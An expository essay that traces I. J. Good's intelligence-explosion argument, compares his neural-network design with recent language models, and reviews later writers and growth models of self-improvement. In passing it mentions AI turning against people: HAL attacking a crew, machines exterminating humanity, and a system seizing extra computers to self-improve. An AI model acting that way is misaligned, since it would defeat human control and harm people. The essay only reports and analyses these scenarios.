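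People usually remember what a statement meant long after they have forgotten its wording. Good explained this as a way to save storage. A listener replaces a particular sound with a word, then replaces the words with their meaning, and has less to store at each stage. Deciding too early can be a mistake, since a sound might be "ferry" or "fairy" until the rest of the sentence makes it clear. Good therefore wanted the machine to carry forward the probabilities of the alternatives where it could.

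To show how many associations the brain could save by storing meanings, Good supposed that people can express each proposition in 100 ways and that the brain stores each wording separately. Linking two propositions would then require 10,000 (100 × 100) associations between wordings. If the brain stored each meaning once, it would need only one. The figure of 100 was a pure guess, and with ten wordings the saving would be only a factor of 100. The calculation also overstates the saving because it assumes that the wordings have nothing in common in the brain, when many of them use the same words. But the number of associations grows as the square of the number of wordings, so storing meanings is worthwhile even when each proposition has a modest number of wordings.

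Good then proposed a measure of what a statement means to a particular person or machine:

log [P(*A* | *T*, *G*, *S*) / P(*A* | *T*, *G*, not-*S*)]

*A* is an assembly that might fire next, *T* is the sequence of assemblies that has just fired, and *G* is the person's current frame of mind. The top line is the probability of *A* if somebody trustworthy has told the person that *S* is true, and the bottom line is its probability if the person has heard that *S* is false. The meaning of *S* is the collection of these values for every *A*, *T* and *G*.

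For example, a traveller who hears that the ferry isn't running might have a 40 per cent chance of thinking next of the bus, compared with 5 per cent if she had heard that it was running. The ratio is 8, so this part of the meaning is three bits. Good compared the statement with its opposite because he didn't want its meaning to depend on what the traveller already believed. If she already knew that the ferry wasn't running, the news would hardly change her thoughts, but its meaning would be the same.

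The comparison also removes some of what a statement is about, because it keeps only the associations that differ between the statement and its negation. "The ferry sank" and "the ferry didn't sink" might be equally likely to make her think of drowning, and the measure then wouldn't count drowning as part of the meaning of either. Good called it only a first approximation, and he didn't expect designers to calculate it. He thought a neural network could learn meanings through experience, so designers wouldn't have to solve all the problems of semantics first.

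### Teaching the machine

In Good's learning rule, each artificial synapse has a limited number of possible strengths. When a synapse helps fire or inhibit a neuron, it has a small chance of moving up one step. When it goes unused for a certain time, it has a small chance of moving down one step. Strong synapses are less likely to move up and more likely to move down, which keeps the synapses from all reaching maximum strength.

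The changes are random so that the machine doesn't change too quickly. If each synapse used has a one in a thousand chance of being strengthened, an experience that uses ten million synapses strengthens about 10,000 of them. This is enough to leave a trace without overwriting what the machine has already learned. Good thought the machine might also need rest to consolidate its learning, though "not by being switched off".

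A human instructor would teach the machine with rewards and punishments, much as people teach a child. In 1962 Good had listed demonstration and reinforcement as the first methods, followed by conversation. The machine would need something like a robot's body, with sight, touch and artificial limbs, so that the instructor could easily see what it was doing. It would also need to be very good at ordinary language, so that the instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good believed that a baby's first familiarity with objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything it learned afterwards. He therefore expected that most of the work would be building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

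Good accepted that the teachers might not understand the result. In a note to the 1962 essay, he suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers didn't fully understand the logic of its decision. Reinforcement was likely to produce such decisions.

### Good's design and the language models of 2025 and 2026

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. The models of 2025 and 2026 resemble Good's machine in several important ways, but they learn differently.

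| What Good expected | Large language models of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| A vast neural network working in parallel | Billions to trillions of adjustable weights, on chips that do thousands of calculations at once |
| Radio links between artificial neurons | Ordinary wired chips, with each connection stored as a number |
| Great facility with ordinary language | Their main ability |
| A computer and an information-retrieval system under the machine's control | Many models can run programs and search the web |
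| A robot's body from the start | Mostly text, often with images and sound |
| Teaching by reinforcement and conversation | Mostly prediction of existing text, followed by reinforcement |
| Learning from experience, with periods of rest | Weights that usually stay fixed while people use the model |
| More likely than not before 2001 | No ultraintelligent machine by then |

Good's best prediction was that a network could learn to handle meaning without its designers first defining it. Language models also use probabilities much as he expected. A model gives every possible next token a score, and these scores become log-probabilities once they are adjusted so that the probabilities add up to one. Different wordings of the same idea tend to produce similar patterns of activity in the network, which fits his argument about economy. The models can also use far more context than he thought useful.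 He allowed for about 20 recent thoughts, while some models in 2025 could accept a million tokens.

Good was wrong about the teacher. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens of text. Good thought a person could learn ten million statements. At 20 words each, that is 200 million words, so Kimi K2 was trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. No instructor could provide that much conversation. Prediction also gives more guidance than reward does. If a model gave the correct next token a one-in-eight chance, seeing that token provides three bits of information, whereas a verdict of right or wrong on a whole answer provides at most one bit on average.

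Good's learning rule also differs from the one used for language models. His synapses change at random, depending on whether they have been active. Language models are usually trained by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Good rejected predictable changes because he thought they would alter the machine too quickly, but very small changes avoid this problem. His rule also has no good way to find which of billions of connections caused a mistake.

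Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, close to the thirtieth of the cortex that Good assigned to a word. The match is a coincidence, since the model's engineers were trying to save computation, not copy the brain. The model also avoids the waste that worried Good, because the chips can process many users' tokens at once, and different tokens use different weights.

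The resemblance is some evidence that Good's judgement about machines was sound, but it gives little support to his argument for an intelligence explosion. Good doesn't mention neurons in that argument, and it would be no stronger or weaker for any other kind of machine. Hebb, Rosenblatt and others shared his interest in neural networks without predicting an explosion.

In 1962 Good planned to teach the machine its own construction and then ask it for a better design. Modern networks complicate his argument, because the developers of a language model know its layout and training method but can't explain most of what it has learned by looking at its weights. A model that knew everything its developers know would have the same difficulty. It could still look for better training methods or chips, but it would have to train and test a new model to find out whether they worked.

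## How later writers took up the three ideas

Few researchers took up Good's theory of the brain, but writers on AI still quote his short argument about machines that design better machines. Ashby and Licklider found an important reader sooner, the engineer Douglas Engelbart. His report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), cites all three men. He finished it in October 1962, the month Licklider started at ARPA. Citations, meetings and grants are good evidence of influence. A similar idea is much weaker evidence, because anyone who imagines a very clever machine may wonder whether it could design another.

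### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Engelbart worked at the Stanford Research Institute and wanted to help people with problems that were becoming more complex and more urgent. He writes that people joked during his study that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credits to Ashby. He rejected the term at first because he only wanted to match people's existing intelligence better to their problems, but accepted it after deciding that intelligence comes mainly from organisation. Billions of suitably connected nerve cells are intelligent even though no single cell is. Engelbart thought that good notation, methods and equipment could likewise help a person show more intelligence than they would without them.

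Engelbart changed the meaning of Ashby's term. Ashby's amplifier searches alone, while Engelbart's is a trained person with language, tools and methods, and the person takes part throughout. Engelbart didn't use Ashby's bits or his random trials, so he borrowed little more than the name and the hope of amplifying intelligence.

Engelbart was closer to Licklider, whom he credited with the clearest general case for using modern computers in this way. But Engelbart had been thinking about the idea since around 1950 and didn't get it from Licklider. The earliest source he names is "As We May Think", a 1945 article by the engineer Vannevar Bush about a desk that would store and link a person's documents. Engelbart called the report "the public debut of a dream" in his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*.

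Licklider's funding probably mattered more to Engelbart than his paper did. M. Mitchell Waldrop's biography of Licklider, *The Dream Machine* (2001), similarly traces much of his influence through the people he supported. Good had little influence on Engelbart, who cites Good's 1958 article on finding scientific information, which discusses close cooperation with a computer, but not his 1959 report describing an intelligence explosion.

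Engelbart believed that tools affect how people think as well as how fast they work. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to ordinary handwriting and typing. Writing with the brick was slower and more tiring, and the letters came out larger. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and developed different ideas. The experiment shows that a bad tool makes writing harder, but the tool's effect on ideas is conjecture.

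The research plan is the most original part of the report. Engelbart recommended starting with tools for computer programmers, partly because anyone can check whether a program works. The researchers would also be writing programs, so each improvement would help them make the next. He wanted groups of four to six people to build tools for their own programming and start using them at once. If there were no obvious gains after a year or so, they should adopt more careful scientific methods. Later, one group would keep improving the researchers' tools while another adapted the results for everyone else.

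Engelbart called this feedback "regenerative", a word that engineers used for circuits that feed part of their output back into their input. Licklider and Taylor knew Engelbart's work and may have taken the word from him for their 1968 article, but it was common enough in electronics that they could have chosen it independently.

Engelbart's plan resembles Good's explosion because in both, each improvement helps produce the next. Engelbart wrote that the first stage of research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely". But he gave no reason to expect each round to be faster than the last, and people had to learn and judge every new tool. The historian Thierry Bardini, in *Bootstrapping* (2000), emphasises that Engelbart expected people and tools to develop together. Engelbart was willing to make users train for months on demanding equipment, such as a one-handed keyboard on which they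 pressed several keys at once.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated whether one group could improve its own tools so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson used Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing in 1968, years before most people could use them, yet it never pulled far ahead of everyone else. This is good evidence that better tools don't automatically give their makers a runaway lead. It is weaker evidence against Good's argument, because the machines Good described would do the designing themselves.

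Historians have found more of Ashby's influence outside computing. The philosopher Peter Asaro treats the amplifier as a development of Ashby's theory of adaptation. Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) follows Ashby's ideas to the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the architect Christopher Alexander. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), Alexander adapted Ashby's argument about independent parts, using the example of a hundred flickering lights that settle only when all are off. If every light affects every other, this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or 4 × 10²² years. If the lights form separate groups of ten, each group takes about 2¹⁰ seconds, or 17 minutes. Alexander concluded that designers should divide a problem into parts that affect one another as little as possible.

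### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Histories of the idea that machines will overtake people often begin before Good, with the mathematician John von Neumann. In a tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled one of their conversations. They had discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

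In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/(10 − *t*) is 1 when *t* is 9, 10 when *t* is 9.9 and 100 when *t* is 9.99, but it has no value when *t* is 10. Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and keeps growing.

Von Neumann and Good gave different causes for the change they described. According to Ulam, von Neumann spoke about technology and changes in human life in general and didn't mention intelligent machines, while Good described a particular machine and explained why it would lead to a better one. Good's explosion also doesn't require a mathematical singularity, because machines could far surpass people while improving at a finite rate. Von Neumann's exact words are uncertain, since Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation from memory.

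Von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in his 1949 lectures on automata. He suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, but that above that level construction could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. A more complex machine isn't necessarily more intelligent, however, and Arthur Burks didn't publish the lectures until 1966, the year after Good's monograph.

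### From HAL to Solomonoff

Good first reached a large audience through the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), on which he advised Stanley Kubrick. In the film, the computer HAL turns against a spaceship's crew. In the accompanying novel, Arthur C. Clarke credits "Minsky and Good" with showing how neural networks could grow automatically. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher, also advised on the film. Clarke used Good's idea of a learning network but not his intelligence explosion, since HAL doesn't design a better machine.

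In essays of the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI programs performed poorly largely because computers were far less powerful than brains. He expected faster hardware to close the gap within a few decades. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that machines would eventually handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement. This conclusion is close to Good's, but Moravec reached it mainly by comparing the brain's computing power with the trend in hardware, so the resemblance doesn't show that he got it from Good.

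In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had helped to found the mathematical theory of machine learning, made a calculation about a community of machines that do AI research. If they take four years to double their own speed, they will need two years for the next doubling, then one, then half a year. These times add up to eight years (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8), so their speed would become infinite after eight years, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". At each doubling their speed is 8/(8 − *t*) times the original, where *t* is the number of years since the start, and this formula has a mathematical singularity at *t* = 8.

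No real machines could follow this curve to the end, because they would have about a quarter of a second to complete the thirtieth doubling, including any new hardware they needed. The calculation is still useful for showing what steadily shrinking intervals would imply. It is also a significant variant of Good's argument, whether or not Solomonoff had Good in mind, because it requires only that the machines match human researchers at the start.

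### Vinge's two paths

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's argument with von Neumann's word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took the hardware trend behind this forecast from Moravec.

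Vinge thought von Neumann had still been considering ordinary progress. He himself considered superhuman intelligence essential because without it people would get only a glut of technical riches. He compared its arrival with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt largely at the speed of natural selection, while people can try out actions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that if greater minds made a similar leap, people's existing models would no longer apply.

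Vinge credited Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway" but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought the kind of machine Good described would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The criticism is fair if "pursue" means exploring the consequences in detail, but Good had at least mentioned that machines might exterminate people or make them redundant.

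Vinge's quotation from Good is also incomplete. After the passage on the explosion, Vinge skips to a sentence in the monograph's conclusions, where Good predicts an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge stops just before Good's next prediction, that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Quoting it would have shown that the two men had more in common, since it is the closest Good came to Vinge's own claim that nobody can see beyond the singularity.

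Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent themselves, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that they effectively became superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge called the second and third routes "intelligence amplification" and thought they were probably easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

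His suggestions included letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, combining machine graphics with human taste in art, and treating the internet as a tool made of people and machines. He had hoped this path would be clearly safer, but he decided it only gave people more options. Amplifying a few individuals could create a "sinister elite", and people would still have instincts that evolved through deadly competition.

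Vinge uses the terms "intelligence amplification" and "symbiosis" in his 1993 essay but doesn't cite Ashby, Licklider or Engelbart. By then he could have picked up either term without reading any of them. He had also been interested in the subject since the 1960s, and his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is amplified by a link to a computer. In notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he listed that story under intelligence amplification and Good's monograph under AI. His debt to Good is therefore documented, but his connection with Ashby and Licklider rests on shared terms and similar ideas.

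### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity much better known with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His short history of the idea begins with von Neumann, followed by Good and Vinge. But Kurzweil relied mainly on long-term exponential trends in computing and other technologies, which he extended to a singularity in 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines. Good's argument doesn't depend on such trends, and it concludes that machines would leave human intelligence behind.

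Yudkowsky and Vinge both took part in an online discussion of the singularity that Hanson collected, with contributions from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published his debate with Hanson as a book. In a 2007 essay he distinguished three ideas that people called the singularity. He associated accelerating change with Kurzweil, an unpredictable future with Vinge, and the intelligence explosion with Good.

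This distinction matters because someone can accept one of the ideas without accepting the others. Technology could accelerate without machines redesigning themselves, and people might be able to predict some results of an intelligence explosion. History of Information blurs the distinction when it credits Good with originating the concept of the "technological singularity". Good described one possible cause of a singularity, but he didn't make unpredictability his main point.

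The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed Good early in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to many academics and business leaders. In an excerpt on Bookmate, he wrote that Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects of this scenario". His caution is sensible, given Turing's earlier talks. Bostrom kept Good's term "intelligence explosion" and largely avoided "singularity" because people used it in so many senses. Like Vinge, he considered networks and links between brains and computers, but he thought machine intelligence was likely to go further.

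### What people cut from Good's paragraph

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The monograph opens two pages earlier with the claim that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In an extract from *Our Final Invention* (2013) published by Gizmodo, the writer James Barrat complained that people who quote Good almost always omit both the opening sentence and the condition.

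Actual quotations vary more than this. Vinge and Bostrom both kept the condition and left out the opening sentence. The quotation site organism.earth kept the opening sentence and left out the condition, with a full stop after "need ever make", so readers can't tell that the sentence continues. A Roanoke College course page also stops there, but it marks the omission with dots and adds Barrat's comment that control isn't guaranteed. Virginia Tech's library record uses part of Good's introduction as the abstract, which includes the opening sentence and his theory of the brain but not the intelligence explosion.

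| Where the words appear | "The survival of man depends …" | "the last invention …" | The condition about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom, on Bookmate | No | Yes | Yes |
| organism.earth | Yes | Yes | No, with no sign of a cut |
| Roanoke College | Yes, as a separate quotation | Yes | No, but dots mark the cut |
| Virginia Tech's record of Good | Yes | No | No |

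Five examples are too few to establish how often people make each cut, but they show that Barrat's complaint about the condition doesn't apply to two of the most influential books and essays on the subject. He was right that both omit the opening sentence.

Each omission changes what Good seems to be arguing. He wrote that people could stop inventing things once they had built the machine, but only if the machine would help them control it. Without that condition, he appears to promise that they could stop regardless. Without the opening sentence, in which he urges people to build the machine soon, he can look like a detached forecaster or an early critic of AI.

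### Citations in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 "intelligence explosion" was common enough that writers could use it without explaining its origin. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes three works with the phrase in their titles. One is a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, which expects the explosion in 2027.

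Licklider and Engelbart are better known in research on how people work with computers, where researchers often cite them as forerunners of AI assistants. People now cite Ashby mostly for the law of requisite variety, especially in work on management and control. His intelligence amplifier is less well known, although people often describe AI products as "amplifying" or "augmenting" human intelligence. Most of these products are closer to Engelbart's version, because a person works with the machine.

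Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, kept Good's phrase but argued that the usual picture of one mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expected intelligence to grow through interactions among many AI systems and people, as it did in earlier evolutionary transitions. This is closer to Engelbart's emphasis on organisation than to Good's single machine. But Good's argument could still apply to a group of machines if the group designed better members.

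*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent work to draw on Good. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that computer scientists have long theorised that AI systems would design better successors, and they cite Good's monograph, Turing's 1951 lecture and the essay by Evans and colleagues. Listing these together hides how much they differ, since Turing's forecast didn't depend on machines designing successors.

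Chan and colleagues cite Good again when they write that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history. This summarises his opinion fairly, but a 1965 monograph can't be evidence about the effects of AI in 2026. For evidence of those effects, they use recent data on AI research. Their main text doesn't cite Ashby or Licklider, although some of what it describes fits Licklider's interim period. Chan and colleagues repeat Anthropic's report that AI systems, under only high-level human supervision, completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

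They also redefined Good's intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It could begin with AI systems taking over a growing share of research tasks, with many copies working at once, rather than with one machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at about the running costs of 2026, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

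Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements, because a company can put a better AI system to work almost immediately, while new chips and buildings take years. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but they say only that it could. It might be slowed or prevented if good ideas become harder to find, if experiments lack computing power or training lacks data, if some tasks resist automation, or because some work, such as training a large model, takes a long time.

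## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Licklider and Taylor described computers that help people build better computers, and Ashby's amplifier could in principle have searched for a better amplifier. Only Good's account depends on the size of each improvement. For his explosion to happen, a percentage gain in one machine's intelligence has to produce an equal or larger percentage gain in the next machine's, or the gains have to shrink slowly. The generations also have to follow one another quickly. Good called the explosion unquestionable without estimating the gains or the time between generations.

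### How repeated gains add up

Suppose each machine is 50 per cent more able than the one that designed it. After ten generations, ability is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times its starting level. If the gain instead halves with each generation (50 per cent, 25, 12.5 and so on), ability never passes about 2.4 times its starting level. The table adds one case between these two and one beyond them.

| Each gain compared with the one before | Growth after ten generations | Limit |
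|---|---|---|
| A tenth larger | about 330 times | None |
| The same | about 58 times | None |
| A tenth smaller | about 16 times | about 87 times |
| Half as large | about 2.4 times | about 2.4 times |

In the third row the gains diminish, yet the last machines are still 87 times as able as the first. Good's argument requires only that machines become far more able than people, so diminishing returns don't defeat it unless they diminish fast enough to prevent that.

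To include time, we can write the speed of improvement as

dI/dt = cI^a

Here I is ability, c sets the starting speed, and a measures how strongly present ability affects further progress. If a is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last. If a is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability becomes infinite at a definite date. Starting from an ability of 1, the solution is I = [1 + (1 − a)ct]^(1/(1 − a)), or e^(ct) when a is 1. The table uses c = 0.5 per year.

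| a | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 12 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 58 | 795 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 148 | about 13,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 1,024 | about 10 trillion |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite after 2 years | |

As with Solomonoff's curve, real machines would run out of some resource before the end of either of the last two rows. The first column matters more in practice because, after a year, growth with an a of 0.9 looks almost the same as growth with an a of 1.1, so people can't tell from a short record of progress which kind they are living through. Growth with an a below 1 never stops, but its percentage rate falls over time.

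AI could also speed up research without changing a. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover gains that explode, fizzle out, or merely multiply the speed of progress. In the last case, c rises and a stays the same. If c doubles, progress reaches every level in half the time, but the later doublings come no faster than the earlier ones.

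The value of a also depends on the scale. Chalmers points out that an argument for an explosion that works on one measure of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. If successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale, they score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale that counts doublings, so exponential growth on the first scale is linear growth on the second. The claim of an explosion is meaningful only if the scale tracks something people care about, such as how much research a machine can do.

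### What Ashby's limits allow

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), looks like an obstacle to any such growth. Suppose a regulator faces 16 disturbances, each of which needs a different response to produce the wanted outcome. If the regulator has only four responses, it can't reduce the number of outcomes below 16 ÷ 4 = 4. The disturbances have four bits of variety and the responses have two, so at least two bits remain in the outcome. The regulator would need 16 responses to hold the outcome steady.

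A machine with a fixed set of responses therefore can't control an ever more complicated world, however cleverly it chooses among them. The law doesn't rule out a machine acquiring more responses, or designing a successor that has them, but it doesn't show that a machine can do either.

In "What Is an Intelligent Machine?" (1961), Ashby applied a similar limit to intelligence. He used the word mainly for goal-seeking, which shows in appropriate selection, and regarded processes peculiar to the living brain as neither intelligent nor stupid. He reasoned that selecting better than chance takes information, so a machine's intelligence can't exceed its capacity to receive and process information. He thought people could make machines as intelligent as they liked within that limit, with no ceiling at the human level.

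How quickly a designer can get information affects the speed of Good's explosion. Choosing one design out of a million takes about 20 bits. If the designer starts with no idea which is best, and each trial takes a month and gives only a pass or fail, the choice takes at least 20 months. A cleverer designer could choose faster by starting with more knowledge or by measuring more in each trial. It could also learn more from old results, as Kepler did when he found elliptical orbits in Tycho Brahe's observations. But it can't extract information that the results don't contain.

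Ashby later used a physical limit on processing to argue against theories of the brain that would require it to examine every combination of many variables. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann had argued from quantum theory and relativity that a gram of matter can process no more than about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10⁹² bits. A panel of 400 lamps, each on or off, has about 10¹²⁰ patterns, so even that computer couldn't go through them all.

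Bremermann's limit rules out infinite intelligence and exhaustive search, but it leaves a great deal of room above the brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is a generous estimate, a machine of the same mass at the limit would be about 10³² times as fast, enough for about 180 successive gains of 50 per cent. Engineers may never come anywhere near the limit, but it doesn't stop Good's explosion at any level that matters to people. Ashby's limits show that an explosion would need computing and information from outside.

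In 1962 Good expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years, but he admitted that it was hard to see where the "saturation point" would be. He also worried that a very large brain might be impossible to organise, which is a reason why the value of a could fall as machines grow. A machine with 1,000 parts has about half a million pairs of parts that might interfere with one another, and one with 10,000 parts has about 50 million.

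R. A. Fairthorne's warning to Good about small artificial networks has held up better. He compared the problem to the "scale effect" in mechanical engineering. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a beam, it weighs eight times as much but its cross-section is only four times as large, so a model bridge can stand when the full-sized one would collapse. Likewise, an improvement that works in a small network may fail in a large one, or work much better there. A machine that designs its successor would then have to run large experiments, which take time and computing power.

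### From "unquestionably" to a premise

Chalmers turned Good's confident claim into a premise that people could dispute. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first machine to surpass people is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, it can then design one at least 10 per cent better than itself, and so on. The thesis needn't hold for ever, because a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations at 10 per cent, or 12 at 50 per cent.

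Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this argument. He gave the example of gains that fall from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, which never add up to 22 per cent. But he thought 10 per cent more ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought Turing was only slightly better at designing things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

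The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, found two faults in this comparison. It covers only one early moment in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

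Both criticisms are correct. Chalmers can avoid the shift by talking only about an ability that helps to reproduce itself, such as programming, rather than intelligence, and he does this elsewhere in his paper. That makes the thesis more plausible, because a better programmer can write better programming tools. But as Chalmers also recognised, an explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it didn't bring along the ability to do science or run an economy. The Turing example still doesn't help, because the computers in it couldn't design anything.

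*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the return on "cognitive reinvestment" as unknown. This return is how much more an AI can improve by using its improved abilities on itself. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

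That speed depended on delay as well as on k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction couldn't grow without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction in a model of AI research. The outcome there depends on how much better AI helps research, how much harder progress becomes at the frontier, and how long an improvement takes to increase research ability, including the time needed to train and test a new model.

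Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Returns might grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. With logarithms to base 2, a million units of work would buy about 20 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 20 would add almost nothing.
- **Combustion (k just above 1).** AI would gradually speed up the whole economy, and no single system would contribute much of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double every month to every year.
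- **Explosion (k well above 1).** One system would rewrite its software or acquire more computers, and improve quickly before anyone had to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky argued that returns did not seem to collapse during human evolution, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified", and like Good's comparison of the lizard and the baby, it uses elapsed time to measure difficulty. His better argument is that people have reinvested their discoveries in farming, science and computers, but never in larger or faster brains. Steady economic growth is therefore weak evidence about a machine that could enlarge its own brain.

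Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides the rate of improvement into two parts:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. This formula fits the growth equation. Suppose the machine does all the design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, a is 1. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, a is 0 and improvement is steady. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, a is 2. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

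The formula is sound but predicts little without evidence about recalcitrance. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might drop after the first computer copy of a human brain, because engineers could then simplify the copy, or when an AI trained on a small database moved on to the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains could be real and quick, but he objects that they would soon run out, and a sustained explosion needs a continuing series of them.

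### Harder ideas and moving bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that growth as extreme as an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence, though he doesn't claim it is physically impossible. He then compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but chip research became 18 times less productive, so companies had to put in far more effort to keep up that pace.

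Stricter testing rules account for some of the fall in drug approvals, but the chip figures are hard to dismiss. Thorstad adds that discoveries get harder to make whoever is looking for them, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help. This is true of the difficulty of each discovery, but the speed of progress also depends on the number and skill of the researchers. Unlike a new drug, a better AI researcher can work on the next discovery. The speed of progress therefore depends on how much research ability each discovery adds compared with how much harder the next one is.

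Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, computing power grew exponentially while the programs' ratings rose only in a straight line. However, these ratings are logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Neither the ratings nor the odds show how much better such a program would be at research.

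Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. The same arithmetic limited the gains from Licklider's partnership. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made bottlenecks central to his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an excerpt from a podcast interview, he agrees that recursive self-improvement is real but says it usually isn't explosive, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

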